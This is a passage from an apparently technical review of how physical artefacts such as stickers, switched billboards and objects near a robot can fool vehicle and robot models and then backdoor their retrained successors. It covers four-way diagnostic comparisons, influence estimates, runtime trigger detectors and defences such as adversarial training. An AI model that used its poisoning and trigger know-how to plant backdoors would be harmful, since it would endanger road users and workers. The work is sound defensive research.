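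Data can contain misleading regularities even when no one has tampered with it. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found that public image collections already contain many pairs of objects that appear together, and that some of these objects can serve as triggers. Training the backdoor still required relabeling the pictures. A similar case on a workbench would be a tape dispenser that is there during every packing job and at no other time. The model may come to use it as a sign that packing is due.

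An experiment has shown that an object near a workspace can become a persistent poison if a demonstrator supplies wrong movements. This is unlikely if the demonstrators are honest and the object just happens to be there. Either way, the error would appear only when the object is present, so an object found in every workshop could cause the error in all of them.

### Has anyone followed a fooled machine through to its retrained model?

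A full test would start with a physical artefact that fools a vehicle or robot. Researchers would then pass the machine's own recordings through a realistic upload rule, a label source and a selection step, and retrain the model twice, once with the captured scenes and once without. No published study of vehicles or robots appears to have done all of this.

Patel and colleagues came closest to showing that a physical attack on driving could become a persistent poison, but their experiment did not require the billboards to fool the original model or get past an upload rule. Boisvert and colleagues tested more of the process, from a misled teacher to its student, but they used software agents and did not report results for a comparison student trained on clean recordings.

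The way researchers divide up the subject may be part of the reason. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, sorts attacks by whether they target the data, training or inference stage (inference is the use of the finished model). Gupta and Passerone likewise list evasion and data poisoning separately in a list of eight. An evasion attack that turns into poisoning involves two stages, and a team that specialises in one has little reason to work on the other.

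The verdicts below apply to a developer that uses people or a strong offline model to label most of its data. The last column lists what would change each verdict.

| Attack family | Verdict | Basis | Where a learned error would show | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers that hide or alter a sign | More likely to improve the model | Reasoning, with related evidence from half-hidden signs | Only with the sticker | Labels from the deployed model: plausible |
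| False signs | More likely to improve the model | Reasoning | Ordinary driving, if the model ignores unusual real signs | Labels from the deployed model: plausible |
| Billboard pictures matched to traffic lights | Shown in an experiment | Evidence, in simulation only | When the pictures return | An upload rule or selection step that drops the scenes: unlikely |
| Altered lane markings | Plausible but untested | Reasoning | Ordinary driving, near cracks and repairs | Human steering as the label: more likely to improve |
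| Projected phantoms | Plausible but untested | Reasoning | Partly in ordinary driving, near printed figures | Lidar or radar labels: more likely to improve |
| False lidar returns | Unlikely | Reasoning | Ordinary driving, faintly | Lidar labels for camera data, and many affected cars: plausible |
| Tape on a sensor | Unlikely | Reasoning | Only with a similar mark | A small robot fleet with one job per robot: plausible |
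| Misleading depth patterns | More likely to improve the model | Reasoning | Ordinary driving, near striped surfaces | Labels from two-camera matching: plausible |
| Written commands | Plausible but untested | Reasoning, with evidence from software agents | Only with the phrase, or near any roadside text | Drivers who ignore the sign as the label: more likely to improve |
| Everyday objects near a robot's workspace | Shown in an experiment | Evidence from two real arms, with movements that the researchers had altered | Only with the object | Honest demonstrators: unlikely |

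## How can an operator tell a fooled model from a corrupted one?

A car that learned a wrong answer from captured scenes makes the same mistake on the road as a car fooled by a sticker on the spot. To tell the two apart, an operator can run the models from before and after the training update on the same scenes, with and without the sticker.

### The four-way comparison

1. Choose the two models. The old one must date from before the fleet first recorded the artefact, which may be several releases back. The new one is the model that made the mistake.
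2. Film pairs of scenes that differ only in the artefact, such as a marked stop sign and the same sign, from the same positions and in similar light, after someone has cleaned it. If only recordings remain, an engineer can paint the marking out, but the editing may itself affect the models.
3. Add scenes with the marking on other signs, and with a harmless sticker of the same size. The harmless sticker shows how many errors come simply from covering part of the sign.
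4. Run both models on every scene and count the errors. A robot has to attempt the task again, on the machine or in a simulator, because a replayed recording doesn't change when the robot moves differently.

Write $E$ for the share of errors on plain scenes and $E^{+}$ for the share on the same scenes with the artefact. Two differences summarise the four results:

$$G = E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}} \qquad\qquad B = (E^{+}_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{new}}) - (E^{+}_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

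$G$ is how much worse the new model is on ordinary scenes. $B$ is how much the update changed the effect of the artefact. The table gives invented error counts for 100 test passes.

| Pattern | Old model, plain | Old model, artefact | New model, plain | New model, artefact | $G$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weakness | 1 | 60 | 1 | 58 | 0 | −2 |
| New backdoor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 85 | 0 | 81 |
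| General damage | 1 | 4 | 14 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Lesson well learned | 1 | 60 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −52 |

If the artefact fools the models from before and after the update about equally, this points to an ordinary evasion attack on a weakness that the update neither created nor fixed. A backdoor planted by an even earlier update would produce the same pattern, so the age of the old model matters.

A new backdoor shows up as an error that only the new model makes, and only with the artefact in view. But retraining changes a network in many ways, and the same four results could appear if it had only made the new model easier to fool with that artefact.

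If the new model also does worse on scenes without the artefact, the update has damaged it generally, and the artefact may not be the cause. If the new model has learned to handle the artefact correctly, the captured scenes probably reached training with the right labels.

Small tests can mislead. A robot that makes no mistake in 30 runs could still have an error rate of about 10%.

### The figures from *Bait and Switch*

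The billboard experiment by Patel and colleagues provides part of the comparison. The table shows accuracy, so higher is better. They don't report results without billboards, and the last column is invented to show how an operator would read the results.

| Model | Billboards with switched pictures | No billboards | No billboards (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained in the first town | 65.51% | Not reported | 66% |
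| Retrained with bait at 3 lights | 77% | Not reported | 97% |
| Retrained with bait at 18 lights | 62% | Not reported | 95% |
| Retrained without bait | 98.25% | Not reported | 98% |

(The old model's score probably belongs in the first column, because the paper describes the second town's test images as including billboards.)

With bait at three lights, accuracy rose from 65.51% before the update to 77% after it. An operator who tested only with billboards would have called this an improvement, although the bait had left accuracy 21 percentage points lower than clean retraining did. With bait at 18 lights, accuracy hardly changed, which looks like a weakness the model already had.

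An operator could identify the problem by comparing each model's scores with and without billboards. In the invented figures, billboards lower the old model's score by less than one point and lower the score of the model with 18 baited lights by 33 points, which is the pattern of a backdoor. If that model had instead scored 63% without billboards, the result would indicate general damage.

### Retraining without the suspect scenes

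The stronger test applies the definition of a persistent poison directly by adding the model in the table's last row. To build this comparison model, the developer deletes the captured scenes and any synthetic copies, then retrains with the same remaining data, starting parameters and settings. Suppose the model trained with the captured scenes misreads the marked sign in 85 of 100 passes. If the comparison model misreads it in 5, the captured scenes caused the error. If the comparison model misreads it in 82, something else caused it.

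Each comparison model costs about as much as the training run it repeats. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining for every candidate set of robot demonstrations prohibitively expensive. But an operator who suspects one artefact has only one set to leave out, so retraining may be affordable for a small robot model that starts each round from the same pre-trained parameters.

Random variation can multiply that cost. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, treat the question as a statistical test. They imagine training many times with the suspect data and many times without it, and ask how easily someone could tell the two groups of results apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, one number is enough to describe the answer:

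$$\mu = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{standard deviation between runs}}$$

A common rule of thumb puts the number of runs needed in each group at about $16/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the effect divided by the standard deviation between runs. Suppose the misreading rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. For an effect of 25 points, $\mu = 5$, and one run per group is usually enough to detect it. For an effect of 3 points, $\mu = 0.6$, and detecting it takes about 44 runs per group, or 88 training runs in total.

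The average effect of removing a training example can also hide how often the removal helps. Panda and colleagues compare two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only one time in ten. The averages are the same, but a developer who retrains once will probably notice only the first.

Patel and colleagues repeated their experiment with billboards at randomly chosen lights (three times according to the text, five according to a caption). A 21-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3.5-point gap between the old model and the one with 18 baited lights could be.

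### Estimating the influence of single scenes

When the operator doesn't know which scenes to leave out, influence functions offer a cheaper guide. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, they address the question of how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. The estimated change in a test result $f$, such as the loss on a marked stop sign, is

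$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\ \nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters move in response to that gradient. $\nabla f$ is the sensitivity of the test result to each parameter. If $f$ is a loss and $\Delta f$ is negative, the model would do better without the example.

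A robot needs a different $f$, because a small error in copying recorded movements may or may not ruin the task. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) runs the trained robot, scores each run as a success or a failure, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to those outcomes. An operator could do these runs with the artefact in view and first inspect the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures. Agia and colleagues report that their method picked out misleading associations in the data, which an artefact can leave even when every label is right.

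The calculation takes a lot of computing for large models. Xu and colleagues cut it from 8,054.6 to 25.7 hours on one graphics processor, for a robot model with billions of parameters trained on 50 tasks. In their real-robot test, a model trained on two-thirds of the data, selected using the estimates, succeeded in 68% of 150 attempts, compared with 60% for a model trained on all the data and 50% for one trained on a random two-thirds. The gap of 12 successes between the first two could be chance, but the gap of 27 between the selected and the random data is less likely to be.

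Choosing useful training data is easier than predicting the exact effect of removing a few scenes from it, and those predictions are unreliable for deep networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that influence-function estimates match actual retraining well for linear classifiers but poorly for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet.

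Researchers have not agreed on why influence functions are fragile. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the proposed explanation unclear. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) trace the main limit to parameters drifting apart during training, which makes an example's influence fade even without randomness in training. With randomness, the order of the data also matters. When Panda and colleagues swapped two images of the digit 1 in a small network's training order, the estimated influence of one dropped sharply.

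Captured scenes are also difficult because they resemble one another. If 360 frames train the model to give the same wrong answer, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing. Once the model has learned that answer, each frame barely changes the parameters, so its estimated influence can be close to zero. It therefore makes sense to use the estimates to find suspect frames, then retrain without the whole group.

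Panda and colleagues' own method estimates the influence of a group of training examples and allows for randomness within a single training run. They report that it reliably found poisoned examples that shifted the opinions expressed in the output of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. However, it takes measurements at every training step, so a developer has to plan for it before training starts.

An operator who has confirmed a few captured scenes can also search for others like them. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) used two confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images to search CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and found at least 480 of the 500 poisons aimed at single target images. Roughly a third to a half of the images they removed were harmless, but these made up at most about 1% of the data. The search was less thorough against backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of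 the time after cleaning. Those poisons were faint digital changes or small patches that are easy to overlook. A visible sticker should be easier to search for, though it looks different in each recording.

### When nobody suspects the artefact

None of these tests can begin until somebody suspects a particular object. Runtime detectors, which monitor a robot's model while it works, could raise that suspicion. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that records a model's internal activity in normal runs and flags runs that depart from it. The detector then covers small patches of the image, each at most about 6% of it, and looks for one that returns the activity to normal when covered. In simulation, it flagged 3,989 of 4,000 runs with a trigger in view and none of 4,000 without one.

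*TMT*, which presents a competing detector, reports weaker results for TrustVLA. In a test with an ordinary-looking object as the trigger, on tasks the detector had not seen before, an adapted version of TrustVLA caught 18% of the triggered runs and raised false alarms in 51% of the normal ones. TMT caught 83% with 9% false alarms. On a real arm, TMT caught every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did a simple general-purpose anomaly detector. TMT's developers chose and adapted the rival methods themselves, so an independent test could give different rankings.

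Neither detector can tell an evasion attack from a backdoor by itself, because both learn what is normal from the suspect model's own runs and have no older or cleaner model to compare it with. An alarm means that the model's activity is unusual, and a patch that fools an unpoisoned model might also cause that. The TMT paper describes a "confirmed" backdoor incident, but the confirmation comes from the detector's second score, not from outside evidence. Covering the object and seeing the robot recover doesn't settle the question either, since a fooled model would also recover once the patch was removed. The main tests in both papers also use models that researchers had already poisoned, so an alarm during a triggered run was always correct.

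An alarm is still useful because it gives the operator a time to examine and, with TrustVLA, a region of the image. The operator can then use the object found there in the four-way comparison.

### What each diagnosis calls for

| Diagnosis | The object | The training data | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weakness | Remove it | Add its scenes with correct labels | Keep the current one until the next retraining |
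| New backdoor | Remove it and look for copies | Correct or delete the captured scenes | Return to the earlier model, then retrain |
| General damage | Removing it changes little | Find the data responsible | Return to the earlier model, then retrain |
| Lesson well learned | Remove it anyway | Keep the scenes | Keep the new one |

Returning to an earlier model doesn't fix an old weakness, because the earlier model has it too. It is the fastest way to remove a new backdoor, but the operator loses everything else the update improved. In *Bait and Switch*, the old model performed worse in the second town than the model with three baited lights, even when the switched billboards were in view. In that case, a developer would do better to keep the new model while preparing a clean one, provided the old model is no better at lights without billboards.

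Correcting labels works only where they are wrong. Every label in *Bait and Switch* was right, so the developer would have to delete the baited scenes or add recordings in which the pictures don't match the lights.

One object can also both fool a model and poison its training data. Suppose the old model misreads a marked sign in 30 of 100 passes, the new model misreads it in 90, and a model retrained without the captured scenes misreads it in 30 again. Deleting the scenes would remove the poison but leave the original weakness, while correcting their labels could reduce both.

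If full retraining would take too long, the operator can repair the model with pairs of scenes like those from the four-way comparison. TMT's developers ran a frozen copy of the poisoned robot model without the trigger, and trained a second copy to output the same actions with or without it. In simulation, success with the trigger in view rose from less than 1% to between 92% and 96% for three backdoors, and success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The clean-data fine-tuning that failed on Zhang and colleagues' industrial arm had no such pairs. TMT's developers call their repair results preliminary, and they knew the exact trigger. An operator who has found only one of two triggers would repair the model against only that one.

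Until a repaired model is ready, software can blank out the suspicious part of the image. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on the colour-sorting task, the arm finished the job in all five runs with the trigger object in view, although they also recorded the planted mistake in one of those runs. Their method assumes that the object lies away from the work, so it would miss a mark on the part the robot is holding.

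## Do protections against one attack also protect against the other?

Blanking out a suspicious object in the camera image works against both evasion and backdoor attacks, because both need the object in view. Most other protections mainly address one of the two attacks, with some working while the car is driving and others on the training data. The standard defence against evasion can make some backdoors easier to plant.

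### Agreement between sensors

A car with cameras and lidar can reject a projected pedestrian because the lidar measures flat road. Comparing sensors fails when one object fools them all, as the 3D-printed cone made by Cao and colleagues did. It also does little to protect against a stop sign altered with stickers, since lidar measures shape and can't easily show what a sign means. The car also has only moments to decide which sensor is right.

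A developer can make the same comparison after the drive, without that time pressure. If a clip's lidar data contradicts its camera-based label, software can hold the clip back until a person reviews it.

Comparing sensors doesn't protect against poisoning when the poisoned data is correctly labeled. In *Bait and Switch*, readings from every sensor would have been consistent with a billboard next to a red light, but the network still learned to use the picture on the billboard as a cue.

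Retraining could also weaken the check. Many driving models combine sensor data in one network, which learns from the training data how much weight to give each sensor. If that data contains many projected pedestrians labelled "nothing there", the network may learn to follow the lidar whenever the camera and lidar disagree. An object that lidar misses would then fool it more easily. This argument is based on reasoning rather than test results.

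### Maps and earlier passes

Stop signs rarely move, so a car whose map shows one at a junction can stop there even if stickers hide it. The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars does something similar during a single approach to a sign. Maps are less useful against false signs, because road workers put up real signs overnight and a car can't safely ignore every sign that its map lacks. Maps don't help at all with pedestrians.

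Developers can look for wrong labels in training data by comparing the labels given to the same object over time. Suppose a fleet's recordings of one sign were labelled "stop" 2,000 times in a row, and then 270 of the next 300 were labelled "speed limit". Either the authorities replaced the sign or the labels are wrong, and a person can find out which by looking at a few pictures. The developer needs the location of each clip and recordings from before the artefact appeared. If the fleet updates its map from what the cars detect, the map may contain the same mistake as the labels and seem to confirm them.

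### When protection against evasion makes backdoors easier

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone alters the picture, but Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that it can make the network more vulnerable to backdoors. They trained networks of the same design on poisoned images, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. The poison was a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from one class and all with the correct label. The last column shows how often the sticker then made the network assign that class to other test images.

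| Images | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

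Adversarial training still made the backdoor more successful when only 1% of the data was poisoned, raising its success rate from 15.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 20.8% on ImageNet. The increase also occurred when the sticker appeared in a random corner of each picture.

Weng and colleagues think this happens because adversarially trained networks rely less on faint patterns and more on bold ones, such as stickers. That explanation fits one of their results less well. A trigger that people would hardly notice, which only removed the blue from a small area, also worked better after adversarial training (72.4% versus 33.5% without it, on CIFAR-10).

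Another reason may be that a network is less often sure of the right answer when every picture is under attack, so a sticker that survives the attack becomes useful evidence.

This experiment resembles capturing a scene and labelling it correctly. A developer who uses adversarial training and adds hundreds of pictures of one sticker on stop signs, all labelled "stop", creates the same conditions, although the pictures make up a much smaller share of the data than in the experiment.

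### How far the trade-off holds

In the meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper in 2020, the reviewer found the effect interesting but questioned how Weng and colleagues described it. The reviewer proposed a narrower reading, that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the label. Later results mostly support that reading.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training defeated the backdoor. Ordinarily trained networks learned it perfectly from every poisoned data set, but it succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time on adversarially trained networks. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis with the same experiment, identifies the data as MNIST, which Weng and colleagues also used. The labels probably explain why the results differ from theirs. As the poisoned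 share grew, the adversarially trained network's error on its own training set rose from 2% to 33%, as one would expect if the poisoned digits had wrong labels that the network failed to learn. With a wrong label, the sticker contradicts what the rest of the picture shows instead of supporting it.

According to the thesis, a high loss during adversarial training can also reveal that a data set contains many backdoored examples. This could help detect backdoors in a small robot data set, but a few hundred backdoored frames among ten million would hardly change the average loss.

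Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the result also depends on how the developer attacks the images during training. They call Weng and colleagues' findings incomplete. Larger changes to the images made backdoors more successful up to 12 steps out of 255 in each colour value, which is consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings at 8 steps on CIFAR-10. At 16 steps the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 70%.

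Adversarial training that moves pixels around worked better against stickers than training that changes pixel colours, probably because moving the pixels distorts the sticker. On CIFAR-10, this spatial training cut a patch backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3.03%, while accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left the backdoor working 44.98% of the time. Spatial training did poorly against a trigger blended faintly over the whole picture, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Training with small colour changes worked well against that trigger.

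Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, a loss that few carmakers would accept. Six of the seven backdoors used wrong labels, so the average mostly reflects a different kind of poison from the one Weng and colleagues studied. The tests also didn't measure how well the combined model resists evasion. It was trained with colour changes a quarter of the size that Weng and colleagues used, so it probably gives up some protection against evasion.

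*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train models against poisoning itself. The training program alters some of the images in each batch, as an attacker would, to push the model towards a wrong answer on the others. It then trains on the whole batch with the true labels. The simplest version, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, worked best overall against sticker backdoors.

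When 5% of the training images contained a small logo, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 79.68% to 25.62% and lowered accuracy only from 91.67% to 91.15%. Pasting in patches of random noise instead left the logo working 66.06% of the time, so the practice patches have to resemble the real trigger to some extent. A backdoor that works one time in four is still dangerous on a road, but the method barely affects accuracy and doesn't require the developer to know what the trigger looks like.

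Geiping and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial training against a poison made of faint changes to correctly labelled images. The training cut the poison's success rate from 100% to 5% but lowered the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points. So a defence against evasion can weaken one kind of poison and strengthen another, which in Weng and colleagues' experiment was the visible sticker.

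Newer attacks target adversarial training directly. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is itself a specially designed faint change. In its tests, adversarial training made three networks better at resisting evasion without reducing the backdoor's success. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that adversarial training can still be poisoned with correctly labelled data, including images with tiny stickers. Unlike someone at the roadside, their attacker can read the whole training set and knows which form of adversarial training the developer uses.

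None of these experiments used recordings from a vehicle. According to *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, earlier work on adversarial training against poisoning mostly dealt with wrong labels or backdoors. Correctly labeled recordings of a real sticker, made by many cars from many angles, are closer to the condition in which adversarial training did harm, but its effect in this case is unknown.

Adversarial training did make one repair for poisoned models more effective. Engineers can try to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the model itself, then train the model further on pictures that show the trigger with random labels, so that the model stops linking the trigger to a particular label. On CIFAR-10, a complicated trigger still worked 39.3% of the time after this repair in an ordinary model, but only 1.2% of the time in an adversarially trained one. Weng and colleagues had poisoned one model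 using wrong labels and the other using right ones, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

### Labels from a source the artefact can't fool

An independent label source is the best protection against wrong labels. It can't help a car as it passes the artefact, because the label arrives after the drive, but training the next model on the correctly labelled scene makes that model harder to fool.

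What counts is whether the label source fails on the same scenes as the car. If the upload rule sends only clips in which the car was wrong, the share of wrong labels among them is

$$w = P(\text{label source wrong} \mid \text{car wrong})$$

Suppose the car misreads a marked sign on 60 of 100 passes, and the offline model that supplies the labels misreads it on 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, the offline model mislabels 24 of the 60 uploaded clips, or 40%. If both models fail on the same views, all 40 of the offline model's mistakes are among the 60 clips, and $w$ is 67%. A model that learns the marking as a cue will follow the majority, so it would learn "stop" in the first case and "speed limit" in the second, even though the offline model's error rate is 40% in both.

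A developer can measure how much two models' errors overlap by running both on the same test passes. The overlap is likely to be greater if the models share training data or a foundation model, which is the concern with Waymo's Critic and driving model. It will usually be smaller if the second check uses a different sensor, a later frame from close up, or a person who watches the whole clip. People can be fooled too, though, and a fake roadworks sign may well fool both the driver and the annotator.

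Independent labels would not have helped in *Bait and Switch* either, because every label was already right.

### Retraining on failures

Developers usually fix an evasion weakness by retraining the model on failures found in the field, which is also how captured scenes enter the training data. They can't stop retraining, because an unchanged model does badly in new places. The same 300 clips of a stop sign with stickers on it can repair or poison the next model, depending on how the developer uses them.

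In the unsafe version, the upload rule picks out the clips, a close relative of the car's own model labels them, and a tool for synthetic scenes multiplies them. The new model then passes a test on ordinary streets, where the sticker doesn't appear. Every step works as its designers intended. A safer version uses the same clips and the same upload rule, but differs in four respects:

- The labels come from a source that the artefact doesn't fool, and someone checks them before any software makes copies.
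- The artefact also appears in training pictures that have other answers.
- The developer keeps a list of the added clips and their copies, so that engineers can remove them later.
- The release test includes the artefact, on the original kind of sign and on others, and compares the new model with one retrained without the clips.

The need for other answers is easy to overlook, because the labels may all be right. If the sticker appears only on stop signs, it predicts "stop" perfectly. It carries no information once

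$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{sticker}) = P(\text{stop})$$

Suppose a fifth of the developer's sign pictures show stop signs. To keep the same share among the stickered pictures, the developer needs to add 1,200 correctly labeled pictures of other signs with the sticker to the 300 stickered stop signs. This takes little work because software can paste the sticker into existing pictures. The 300 original clips still teach the model to recognize a stickered stop sign.

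This is much harder when the label is a driver's behaviour. If the clips show drivers braking for a projected figure, the contrasting examples would be clips of drivers who saw the same projection and safely carried on. Engineers can't paste those into the data, and the upload rule may have excluded most of them. A developer could instead label clips of projections by what was really there.

Developers whose robots retrain within hours would have to keep failure clips with unexplained objects out of automatic retraining until someone has looked at the clips. The robots would keep the old weakness during that delay.

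The table compares the protections, listing poisoning through wrong labels separately from poisoning through a misleading pattern in correctly labelled data, because hardly any protection works against both.

| Protection | Evasion | Wrong labels | Right labels, misleading pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sensors | Helps, unless one object fools them all | Helps if the clip includes the other sensors | No help |
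| Map or earlier passes | Helps with fixed objects | Helps if the passes predate the artefact | Little help |
| Adversarial training with small colour changes | Helps, at a cost in accuracy | Depends on the trigger | Can make stickers worse |
| Pasting pieces of other pictures into training images | Not measured | Not measured | Helps partly |
| Independent labels | Helps only the next model | Helps most | No help |
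| Retraining on failures, with the four precautions | Repairs the known weakness | Helps | Helps if the artefact appears with other answers |

### What rules and standards require

None of the main rules for vehicles explicitly treats a physical attack as a threat to training data. UN Regulation 155 makes a vehicle's approval depend on how its manufacturer manages cybersecurity. The 2025 text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the manufacturer to assess the risks from a list of threats. The list includes attacks on servers, false messages, corrupted software updates and interference with sensors, but not attacks on training data.

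The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" and manage risks from its suppliers, which could include a labelling firm. According to GlobalAutoRegs' page *UN R155*, regulators at a 2022 workshop warned against using the list as a checklist and said most of the regulation's effect comes from the risk assessment. A careful manufacturer could therefore include captured scenes in its assessment, but it is less clear that it has to. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign doesn't touch those components.

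Manufacturers also have to monitor vehicles after registration, keep data that helps investigators analyse attacks, and report at least once a year. Those records could help an operator find captured scenes. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates, as the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Manufacturers send retrained models to cars as software updates, but proof that an update came from the manufacturer doesn't show whether the model's training data was poisoned.

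According to the European Commission's summary, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names both data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers of high-risk AI systems should guard against. The legal text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to attacks "trying to manipulate the training data set". That wording may not cover a scene that was meant only to fool a passing car but was recorded and accidentally poisoned training data. Another paragraph of the article is closer to this problem, though it doesn't mention attackers. It requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as can happen when a fooled model labels its own training data.

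Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most cars, because Article 2 of the Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its provisions. The Commission must still take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Whether Article 15 applies to a robot depends on how EU law classifies the machine and its use.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers errors and shortcomings of AI components, including problems with their data, but not deliberate attacks. Under such a standard, a stop sign labelled "speed limit" in the training data would be a data fault, whether or not an attacker put a sticker on the sign. A manufacturer that looks for such faults could find the mislabelled picture without suspecting an attack, provided its checks cover such rare pictures.
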